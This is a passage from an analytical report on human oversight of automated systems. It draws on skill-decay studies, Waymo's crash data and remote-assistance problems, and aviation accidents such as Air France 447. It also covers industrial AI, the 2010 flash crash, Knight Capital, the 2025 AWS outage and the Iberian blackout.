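Aviation rules already require some practice. When Casner's team wrote, pilots could go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight without passengers, but only six months if they wanted to fly on instruments, a skill that is harder to retain. These limits work well for people who have stopped flying, but less well for a long-haul pilot who flies every week and leaves most of the work to the autopilot, unless the rules also require flying by hand.

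Haslbeck and Hoermann recommend extra training or moving pilots between long-haul and short-haul flights more often. Their results make this plausible, but the study measured existing differences in practice and did not test the effect of changing an airline's schedule.

What people practice matters too. Seven of Casner's 16 pilots said that their airline training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the failures no better than the others. Casner's team suggested that the training might cover only a few familiar faults. If so, control room operators who rehearsed the same blackout every year could pass every drill and still be unprepared for a different kind of blackout.

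Doctors at the Polish centres performed 648 of the 1,382 later colonoscopies without AI, which is close to compulsory manual practice. If AI caused the fall in detection, working without it almost half the time did not prevent that fall. Employers might then have to check both how often and how well people work unaided. Sánchez recommends measuring clinicians' performance with and without AI.

The best-supported remedy for learners is an AI that gives hints. Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned students to use one and found that it largely avoided the harm to learning caused by ordinary ChatGPT. This shows that restricting AI can protect learning, but not that hints would maintain an experienced operator's skills.

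Manual practice can also harm the people the system serves. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they did not. If AI helped that much in ordinary clinics, a doctor who examined 100 patients without it for practice would miss adenomas in about eight more of them. At Zhou's hospital, AI made no significant difference, so practising without it there would do patients little harm. Pilots can avoid the problem by practising in a simulator.

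### Skills that people may no longer need

Some lost skills may not be worth preserving. Casner tested pilots on navigating by radio beacon, which none of the 16 practised because computers had taken over that work. Shen and Tamkin left questions about writing code out of their quiz, partly because AI or a web search can easily correct syntax mistakes. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) suggests that reading code is also becoming less relevant, since programmers report reviewing colleagues' code less when they work with AI. But people may still need a skill when the AI is wrong, even if they use it less often.

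Whether a lost skill matters depends partly on what happens when the machine is unavailable. Suppose a hospital performs 1,000 colonoscopies a year and its AI is out of order for 20 of them. If its doctors' unaided adenoma detection rate had fallen by six percentage points, they would miss adenomas in about one extra patient a year. The hospital could avoid this by postponing the 20 examinations. An aircraft in flight, however, cannot wait for a repair, and a software fault could simultaneously affect every control room that uses the same program.

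People also need some skills while the machine is still running, especially noticing that something is wrong and finding out what. Airlines could reasonably let pilots forget how to navigate by radio beacon if they had a reliable second computer to do it. But pilots need to check their instruments against each other whatever navigation equipment they have, and the five pilots with the faulty altimeter did not.

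## Driverless trains, cars and aircraft: operating records and accident reports

Skill tests measure how well people perform without a machine. Operating records and accident reports give a better idea of how often they have to do so on a working railway, taxi fleet or airliner. Driverless metros have the longest record, but they are also the easiest case because their trains run on tracks where nobody else is supposed to be.

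### Metros without staff on board

Railways use a standard scale to describe automation. RailwayNews' *The Ghost in the Machine* explains the scale as how work is split between the driver and the computer.

| Grade | What the system does | What staff on the train do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Drive by sight, as on a tram |
| 1 | Brakes if the train goes too fast or passes a red signal | Drive |
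| 2 | Accelerates and brakes | Close the doors, start the train and handle emergencies |
| 3 | Drives the train from one stop to the next | Look after the doors and handle emergencies |
| 4 | Runs the whole train | Nothing, since the train needs no operating staff on board |

Copenhagen's metro is at grade 4. In 2023 the world had 1,686 km of grade 4 lines, about 9% of all metro track, according to a study by the public transport association UITP and the consultants Roland Berger, summarised in Trackopedia's *Latest news on railway lines, railway infrastructure, track technology*. About 50 projects then under way could double that length by 2030. An older count in the International Railway Journal found 53 lines in 36 cities, and a map in UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* (2020) shows 42 cities. Riyadh now has the longest network, with six lines and 176 km of track, according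 to Gulf News' *List*.

UITP, which represents the industry, says that unattended trains have carried passengers safely and reliably for over 40 years, but it does not compare accident rates in that statement. A fair comparison would be hard because most unattended lines are newer than most lines with drivers, and many have platform-edge doors that stop people falling onto the track.

Paris is a better test because it converted line 1 to driverless trains after more than a century with drivers. According to slides published by the Florence School of Regulation (2016), trains on the line can now run 85 seconds apart, controllers can add trains immediately when a concert ends, and service returns to normal within minutes of an incident. The slides were written to make the case for automation, and the line also got new trains and platform doors, so the absence of drivers does not explain all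 of these results. Still, the conversion is good evidence that a busy old metro can run without drivers.

The remaining staff work in control centres and stations. They matter most when something breaks, but they can also make things worse. In May 2021 a head-on collision between two trains on Kuala Lumpur's driverless Kelana Jaya line injured more than 200 people. One train was running automatically. A member of staff was driving the other, which was empty, by hand after a fault, and Malaysian investigators found that the driver had taken it in the wrong direction. The automatic system would normally have kept the trains apart, but it was not controlling the empty one.

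Metros have another advantage besides closed tracks. When a train's equipment fails, the system can usually stop the train and hold the ones behind it. Passengers may be stuck in a tunnel for an hour, which is unpleasant but rarely dangerous. By contrast, a driverless car that stops when its software can't interpret a situation may block an ambulance.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. It gives more than half a million rides a week, as Sataua reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities:

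| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Over the whole distance, Waymo's cars were in about 180 crashes that injured someone, while human drivers would have been in about 1,020. The reduction in injury crashes was largest for single-vehicle crashes (97%), almost as large for crashes at intersections (96%), and smallest for rear-end crashes (48%).

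American companies must report driverless cars' crashes to the federal government, and Waymo counts these crashes regardless of fault. For human drivers, it uses police records and estimates of miles driven, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. About a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. The adjustment makes little difference to the comparison. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer. The airbag comparison includes no such adjustment.

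IIHS, a research body funded by American insurers, reached a similar result in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). From federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024, it counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company because the others don't publish how far their cars drive.

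The comparison is with all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A city could also try to make its streets safer by getting those people to stop driving. There are no good figures for how far sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can say exactly how Waymo compares with them. Part of Waymo's advantage could also come from using newer cars. Waymo cites an insurance study of 25 million miles, which found that its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent models with human drivers.

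Road type matters as well. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Slower crashes hurt fewer people. Waymo's own comparison covers only city streets, because its cars have driven too few miles on freeways.

Waymo's effect on the number of deaths is also still unknown. Americans die on the roads at a little over one per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had only a few fatal crashes over the distance Waymo's cars had covered. Bryan Reimer of MIT, who studies automated vehicles, raised another difficulty with Sataua. Waymo keeps changing its software, so many of the miles were driven by versions no longer in use.

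None of these limits comes close to explaining an 82% difference. On the city streets where they operate, Waymo's cars almost certainly injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do, though they have done so with some human involvement.

### What remote assistants do

When a Waymo car's software encounters an ambiguous situation, it can send a remote assistant a question, such as whether a road is closed or whether a passenger has left a mess on the seat. The assistant looks at the camera images and replies, and can also suggest a path around an obstacle. Assistants do not steer the cars or watch them continuously, and the software can reject their advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half of the assistants are in the Philippines.

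Companies differ on whether remote staff may drive their cars. In letters published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Tesla wrote that its staff may, as a last resort, drive a stuck car remotely at up to 10 mph. Waymo wrote that its staff cannot drive its cars, though it has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, nobody had used that tool outside training.

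Remote assistants fall between the categories of in, on and out of the loop. They are partly in it for the few seconds that a question from the car lasts. The rest of the time they cannot intervene, because they don't know what the car is doing. They are therefore little help when the software does not detect its own mistake, for example when a car fails to recognise roadworks and so doesn't send a question about them.

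Remote assistants can also introduce errors. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, while other vehicles went past. The car's software then prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether this was a school bus with its signals on, and the assistant said no, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The car drove past the bus. Federal investigators have published only preliminary findings, but these indicate that the car had stopped correctly before the assistant gave the wrong answer.

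No public figure shows how much the fleet depends on such answers. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to tell him, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo replied that the number of requests means little because the software resolves most of them before anyone answers.

The number of assistants doesn't show how much the cars depend on them either. Waymo's cars were driving about four million miles a week. If each answer took 30 seconds and all 70 assistants were always busy, they could answer one question for every three miles driven. If they were busy 1% of the time, it would be one for every 300 miles. The same staff could therefore be serving a fleet that uses people constantly or one that could nearly do without them.

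### When every car needs help at once

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut the power to about 30% of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Human drivers should treat a dark light as a four-way stop and take turns, and Waymo's software does the same. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the software sometimes sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. As the blackout went on into the evening, these requests came in faster than the assistants could answer them, and cars waited in the road.

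During a December power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's cars made nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, according to company data cited by city officials (Wang, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). The SFCTA, the county's transport authority, describes this as more than 1,500 stalled cars, though one car could have stopped several times. People had to go out and move cars in at least 63 cases. Waymo's cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. City dispatchers called the company's emergency line 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

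A company can have enough staff on every ordinary day and still fail like this. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, and each needs one minute of help every ten hours. That is 1,000 minutes of work every 600 minutes, which keeps about two helpers busy on average. If the company employs ten and the cars need help independently of one another, more than ten cars will need it at once for less than one minute a year, so a manager might reasonably conclude that ten helpers are too many.

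If a power failure left all 1,000 cars needing help at once, ten helpers would take 100 minutes to clear the queue, and the average car would wait about 50 minutes. To clear it in five minutes, the company would need 200 helpers, about 120 times as many as are busy on a normal day.

Adding a few more staff would not solve this. The ordinary calculation works only if the cars' difficulties are unrelated, and a blackout gives them all the same difficulty at once. When human drivers faced the same dark traffic lights, each car had its own driver to deal with them. In the calculation above, removing the drivers leaves ten people who can act at the same time instead of 1,000.

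Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, pointed out that some of the stuck robotaxis in the San Francisco queue were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. This is difficult if the software and the assistants treat each car separately. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software.

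Waymo's main remedy was to reduce its cars' need for human help. It can now alert the whole fleet to a regional blackout, so cars at dark traffic lights don't have to contact an assistant. This makes sense, because asking for confirmation was a precaution from the service's early days and the cars had mostly managed without it. But each such change leaves assistants with less routine work, which gives Waymo less reason to employ enough of them for the next emergency, which may not be a blackout. At a public hearing in March 2026, the company would not tell the city how many assistants it has for each car.

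### Freeways and recalls

Waymo began taking passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. In May 2026, after its cars had driven into roadworks, it stopped freeway rides across the country, changed its software, and gradually resumed from late July. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo again stopped freeway rides everywhere. According to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026), the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

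These incidents caused no injuries or collisions. They don't contradict the crash record, which excludes freeways, but they show why that record cannot be extended to new kinds of road. A car that is excellent at junctions may still endanger a road crew working behind cones, and a single mistake at freeway speed could kill several people.

The recalls follow a similar pattern. A recall here usually means a software update. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars because some that had stopped for a school bus set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. In May 2026 it issued another recall because cars slowed for flooded lanes on faster roads but might not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The roadworks recall followed in June because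 the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November 2026. Each covered 4,488 cars, apparently the entire fleet, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. One recall dealt with officers directing traffic by hand, and the company had already updated the software. The other dealt with closed freeway lanes and had no final remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. NHTSA was also investigating school bus violations again, because most of them had happened after Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

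Because Waymo's cars share software, a good fix reaches every car within days, whereas a city would have to teach human drivers the same lesson one at a time. But until the fix arrives, every car has the same weakness, and three cars can enter the same closed road on the same day. The school buses and the roadworks show that a first fix may not work.

The ban shows that people still have the power to restrict driverless cars. California's regulators took the cars off the freeways in less than a week, and the state lost little because passengers could go by ordinary car or by slower streets. Regulators would find such a ban much harder to impose if most people no longer owned a car or knew how to drive. It also helped that the failures were easy to see, and a video of the car and the highway patrol circulated widely.

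### One pilot at the controls

Airliners are more automated than most cars, but they still carry at least two pilots. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot rest during the cruise while the other flies alone, which would allow airlines to make some long flights with fewer crew. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of this idea and of flights with only one pilot on board.

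The 2025 study concluded that, with today's cockpits, nobody could sufficiently show that flying the cruise with one pilot at the controls would be as safe as flying it with two. The case for having one pilot for the whole flight is even weaker, because the cruise is the least busy part.

Its reasons had more to do with the pilot than with flying the aircraft. A pilot alone may fall ill or fall asleep, and the aircraft would need a way to detect this. A resting colleague would have to wake up and understand the situation, and people think slowly for some minutes after waking. Nobody would be there to catch the lone pilot's mistakes or to take over during toilet breaks.

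EASA's conclusion is about what its researchers could demonstrate, not how often such flights would crash, and better cockpits could change it. But airliners with two pilots are already so safe that a new arrangement could be several times more dangerous and still go years without an accident. Regulators can't safely find out how dangerous it is by trying it, so they have good reason to ask for proof first.

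### Air France 447

The crash of Air France flight 447 is the best-known case of automation leaving people with a problem they could not solve. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on the night of 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. The captain had just gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls.

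Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The computers received conflicting speeds, so the autopilot disconnected, followed by the system that controls engine power. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The A330 normally prevents a stall however hard the pilot pulls on the stick, but it cannot do so without reliable data. The crew therefore lost this protection just as they had to start flying by hand.

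The aircraft was otherwise sound. It was flying level at 35,000 feet, and valid speed readings returned within about a minute. If the pilots had kept the nose and the power roughly where they were, they would probably have been fine. But the co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and slowed down. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it.

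The instruments made the situation harder to understand. At very low measured speeds, the computers treated the wing-angle readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The flight director's guidance also disappeared and came back several times, and the BEA thought it might have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up.

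The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and did not work out what was wrong either. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing everyone on board. The crew had much less time to prevent the stall, because in under a minute the aircraft had left the range in which it could fly normally. The BEA concluded that the crew never understood they were in a stall, and probably never understood that they had simply lost their speed readings.

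Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed readings at high altitude. The case closely fits Bainbridge's ironies, because the pilots faced an unfamiliar task with confusing information and only seconds to act. But the computers had withdrawn a protection that existed because pilots sometimes stall aircraft, and it would have prevented this pilot from doing so if the probes had not failed. The crash is therefore stronger evidence for better training and clearer displays than for less automation.

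Air France 447 also bears on flights with one pilot at the controls. It had two, and the second did not correct the first, which might suggest that a second pilot adds little. But the captain returned within two minutes and was still too late to help, which makes EASA's concern about waking a resting colleague look more serious.

### Two other flights

On 24 March 2015 the captain of a Germanwings Airbus A320 left the cockpit during the cruise. The co-pilot kept the door locked, set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet, and let the aircraft fly into a mountain in the French Alps about ten minutes later. All 150 people on board died. The BEA found that the co-pilot had crashed the aircraft deliberately.

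The autopilot followed the pilot's commands exactly. A system able to reject them, or a second person in the cockpit, might have saved everyone. Soon afterwards EASA recommended that airlines always keep two people in the cockpit, although it later relaxed the advice. An aircraft that could override its pilot would protect passengers from another such crash, but would be more dangerous if its sensors were wrong, as Air France 447's were.

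People prevented a disaster on US Airways flight 1549. On 15 January 2009 it hit a flock of geese shortly after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, judged that the aircraft could not reach a runway and landed it on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the bird strike. All 155 people on board survived.

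The crew's checklist for losing both engines assumed that the aircraft would be much higher, and they had no time to finish it. Sullenberger recognised a situation that the checklist's designers had not planned for, and he started the auxiliary generator before the checklist called for it. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2010 report, this kept the flight computers fully powered, so they could still protect the aircraft against stalling as he flew it slowly down to the water.

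The two crews had about the same time between the first sign of trouble and the end of the flight. Air France 447 was easier to save, since it had working engines and was seven miles up. But Sullenberger had seen the birds and felt the engines lose power, so he knew within seconds what was wrong, while the Air France crew had to work it out from conflicting instrument readings.

### What accident reports leave out

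Investigators write long reports about crashes and much shorter ones, if any, about flights on which somebody fixed a problem and landed. The BEA studied 13 earlier cases like Air France 447, in which an A330 or the similar A340 had lost reliable speed readings during the cruise. None of them crashed. Few people have heard of those flights, but they provide as much evidence about pilots as Air France 447, which crashed into the sea.

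Suppose that over ten years autopilots unexpectedly hand over to the crew on 1,000 flights, and two of these crash. The other 998 crews coped, but someone who read only the accident reports would see just the two that failed and might conclude that pilots are a poor backup. Some of the 998 may have prevented a crash, while others only had to hold the aircraft steady until the autopilot came back. Without records of those flights, nobody can tell how many crews were in each group.

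Accident reports also leave out the accidents that software prevents. When software brakes for a child or stops a pilot from stalling, there is usually no accident to investigate. Waymo's figures are more useful than any collection of crash reports because they include the uneventful miles, so a crash rate can be calculated. In aviation, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System partly fills the gap by collecting confidential accounts from crews of things that nearly went wrong. But crews choose what to report, so the accounts are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it does.

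Robotaxi crash records leave out rescues by remote assistants. If an assistant helps a car avoid a crash, Waymo's record counts the trip as a safe driverless one. Senator Markey asked each company in what share of its remote sessions a person changed what the car was going to do. With that number and the miles driven, regulators could estimate how much of the safety record depends on people.

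## Plants, power grids, cloud services and markets: operating records and failures

Gas plants and cloud services have no public record like Waymo's, which lets outsiders compare its failure rate with human performance. Much of the published information about AI in industry comes from companies that build or sell it. Official investigations are more trustworthy, but they usually begin with a failure, and the most detailed ones concern ordinary automation, which follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. These investigations are still relevant to AI because anyone who takes over from a machine needs time, information and working controls, whether or not the machine learned its behaviour from data.

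### What AI runs and what it only advises on

AI already runs part of a gas plant at Fadhili in Saudi Arabia. According to Engineer Live's *AI agency*, the oil company Aramco and the equipment maker Yokogawa have put several AI agents in control of the unit that removes acid gases from the natural gas. The unit uses a chemical called an amine and a lot of steam. The agents learned by trial and error in a detailed simulator before Yokogawa let them control the real equipment, one section at a time. The companies report that the unit now uses 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, and that operators intervene much less often.

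Yokogawa left in place the plant's safety interlocks, which close a valve or stop a pump when a reading crosses a fixed limit, regardless of the controller's commands. The agents can set how much steam to use, but if a bad setting creates a risk of explosion, the interlocks should shut the plant down first.

The savings are preliminary, and the companies do not state the measurement period or the baseline. The figures come from normal operation, so they provide little evidence of how the agents would handle a rare fault. Operators who intervene less often will be less practised when such a fault occurs.

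Aker BP's Yggdrasil field, more than 150 km off the Norwegian coast, will have few people on site but will use AI mainly for advice. Gerhard Koch of Siemens Energy, which supplies the field's control systems, described the plans in POWER. Production should start in 2027. Operators in a Stavanger control room will run three platforms, two of which will normally have nobody on board. AI will warn the operators about faults and recommend what to do first. Starting the whole field with one button remains a long-term aim.

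Koch's company sells industrial AI, but he wants human operators to keep the final authority. He points out that software that gives a slightly different answer each time may be fine for drafting a report but is a risk in a process plant. One wrong step when restarting an offshore field can lead to a week of lost production or force the company to send technicians by helicopter.

Finnish factories seem to be just as cautious with the data networks that connect their machines. Timo Lindfors, who runs the network business of the IT company Advania, told ETN that he knew of no Finnish site where AI changes such a network without human approval. Some sites require a second expert to check even the changes people make. Lindfors wants AI to meet a similar standard and to present a plan for undoing each change before making it. He expects companies to loosen the limits as the systems prove reliable.

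Automation has gone much further in office computing. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, describes its IT support as "no-human operations". In late 2024 its AI only suggested replies to help requests, and staff handled every request. By the third quarter of 2025 the AI was the first to answer low-risk requests, and since early 2026 its agents have planned repairs, tested them and closed the requests themselves. In September 2026 the company decided to have small, fast models sort all incoming problems, which the system then repairs or passes to a person. Staff watch and help the system but no longer intervene in individual tasks.

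Thoughtworks publishes no error rate, so outsiders cannot tell how well this works. It acknowledges that risk is now concentrated in the software that sorts and approves the work, where one bad rule could spoil every repair of a certain kind. But a company can usually reopen a badly handled support request, which may be why Thoughtworks has removed people from tasks that Finnish factories still want a person to approve.

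People can also stay in charge of work that AI does better. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. Google DeepMind's model now makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). Through 6 September, the model had predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts, according to the meteorologist Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026). Its advantage reached 30% for five-day forecasts, and it predicted storm strength about as well as the official forecasts did.

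The forecasters had access to this model, so their judgement probably made the average track forecast worse. This result resembles Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone. But the comparison covers only part of one season, and an average can hide an unusual storm that the model gets badly wrong. A hurricane also takes days to arrive, which gives forecasters time to compare several models and notice when one looks odd. People in the failures described below had much less time.

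### The five-second pause of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$4.1-billion trade set off Wall Street ‘flash crash,’ report finds* (2010). The staffs of two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length and also analyses every trade in the market where the crash began.

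At 2:32 p.m. a group of investment funds began to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on an index of large US companies. They used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. This rule is dangerous in a panic because trading can rise without any new buyers who want to keep the contracts. If other traders start passing the same contracts back and forth, and trading rises from 20,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, the program doubles its own sales from 1,800 a minute to 3,600.

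High-speed trading firms and other short-term traders bought some of the contracts at first, but Kirilenko and colleagues found that together they never held more than 6,000, far fewer than the funds wanted to sell. By 2:45:28 the market had orders to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. The exchange's software then paused trades for five seconds, during which traders could still place, change or cancel orders. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise.

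The five-second pause was too short for anyone to work out what was happening, but nobody needed to, because it let buyers place orders before the next sale pushed the price down again. Prices might have started rising without the pause, but the timing makes that unlikely. They also didn't rise because the big seller stopped selling, since its program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

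The pause applied to the futures contract, not to individual shares, many of which kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after major news. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* explains that the exchange's current system can pause a group of related futures together. The system did so several times on 9 April 2025, when news of a pause in US tariffs caused violent price swings, according to Interactive Brokers.

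### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, had no such pause in its own systems. In late July 2012 it installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent customers' orders to the exchanges. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), that server still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Because of a later change, the old code would no longer stop when it had bought or sold enough shares.

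When the market opened on 1 August, the new orders activated the old code. The server turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades over 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that named the fault, but they were not designed as alarms, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw an enormous position building up in one account. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, gave no warning when Knight passed it, and lagged when trading was heavy. It also had no link to the controls that could have stopped the orders. Staff then made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, according to Sound of Development's *The Knight Capital Disaster*.

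The account had a limit of $2 million. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, counting both the shares it had bought and those it had sold without owning them. If these positions grew steadily, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so enforcing the limit automatically would have stopped the trading almost at once. A supervisor who understood the problem and cut the connection after a minute would still have left the firm with about $150 million of unwanted positions.

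Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges. The SEC (2013) also criticised the firm for reviewing its safeguards mainly by listing its existing controls and checking that they worked, when it should have asked what would happen if the order system went wrong.

### An outage that automation could not repair

On the night of 19 October 2025, part of the automation at the cloud platform Amazon Web Services (AWS) broke a database that many other AWS services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how.

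Computers find the database by looking up its address in DNS, the internet's address book. AWS has hundreds of thousands of DNS entries for this database, too many for people to update by hand. One program writes plans for the addresses, and three copies of another program carry them out. The copies work independently so that if one fails, the others can continue.

That night one copy was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was the latest, but by the time it reached the database's main address, a faster copy had already applied a much newer plan. The slow copy overwrote the new plan with its old one. The faster copy then deleted outdated plans, including the one the slow copy had just applied. This left the address blank and the records too inconsistent for any of the three copies to apply another plan. The extra copies protected AWS if one broke down, but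 not if there was a flaw in how they worked together.

Engineers found the source of the problem in 50 minutes. They had to repair some internal tools before continuing, and they restored the address by hand after a little over two and a half hours. But the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its up-to-date records for many of them. It tried to renew all those records at once, much as San Francisco's robotaxis all sent requests for help at once, and the renewals expired before it could finish.

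AWS had no established procedure for this. The engineers tried several remedies, then limited incoming work and restarted selected machines. They recovered the records about three hours after restoring the address. Later that morning, automatic health checks started taking healthy equipment out of service, so the engineers switched off that part of the automation too. The disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours. Afterwards, AWS disabled the address-book automation worldwide until it could fix the flaw.

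Thoughtworks writes that under its new arrangement people can only observe the system that does the operational work, "not work on it directly". The AWS engineers ended the outage by working directly on the automation and, in places, turning it off. A capable AI agent might have found the blank address in less than 50 minutes, and companies will have good reason to use agents for this. But an agent that depended on the same database might have stopped working too.

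### Half a minute in Spain and Portugal

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years. It was also the first that began with voltage rising too high.

Lightly loaded power lines tend to raise the voltage. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can lower it by absorbing reactive power. Some of this happens automatically, but control room operators also connect and disconnect lines and reactors, as ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) describes.

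Shortly after noon, power began to swing back and forth across the grid. Spanish and French controllers followed an agreed procedure, connecting extra lines and reducing the flow between the two countries. This calmed the swings but also raised the voltage, because each line now carried less power. The increase did not take the voltage beyond the permitted range, but generators then began to disconnect.

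| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Plants supplying 355 megawatts (MW) disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants supplying 727 MW disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants supplying 928 MW disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe's grid |
| 12:33:21 | The ordinary lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
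| 12:33:24 | The system collapses |

Protective equipment disconnects a generator when the voltage gets too high. Some of these generators had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them pushed the voltage higher and made the next disconnection more likely. At least ten of the disconnections broke the rules, according to Digital Substation, and some generators disconnected instantly when they should have stayed connected through the disturbance.

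The controllers still had unused shunt reactors, which lower the voltage when connected. Only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, partly because the controllers had disconnected some reactors when earlier swings pulled the voltage down. They had the authority, the equipment and probably the skill to connect the rest, but they operated the reactors by hand and could not connect them in the few seconds they had.

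The automatic defences also failed to stop the blackout. Both countries' systems started disconnecting customers, which is the right response when a grid has too little power. Doing so could not fix excess voltage, and may have worsened it by reducing the load on the lines. ENTSO-E found no single cause, so faster reactors alone might not have prevented the blackout.

### Restarting a grid

Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reports that it had power at a substation in Hernani, near the French border, ten minutes after the collapse. Spain could restart its grid with power from France and Morocco. Portugal's only neighbour, Spain, had also lost power, so Portugal had to rely on a black start, which means starting a power station without outside electricity. Most stations cannot do this because their own pumps and controls need power. Portugal began with Tapada do Outeiro, a gas-fired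 station that supplied parts of Greater Porto, according to REN (2025), the country's grid operator.

Spain used black starts as well, mainly at hydroelectric plants. Each plant first supplies a small island of customers. Operators then gradually add power stations and customers, keeping supply and demand in balance. Once several islands are stable, operators connect them. Adding too many customers too early can black out an island and force operators to restart it.

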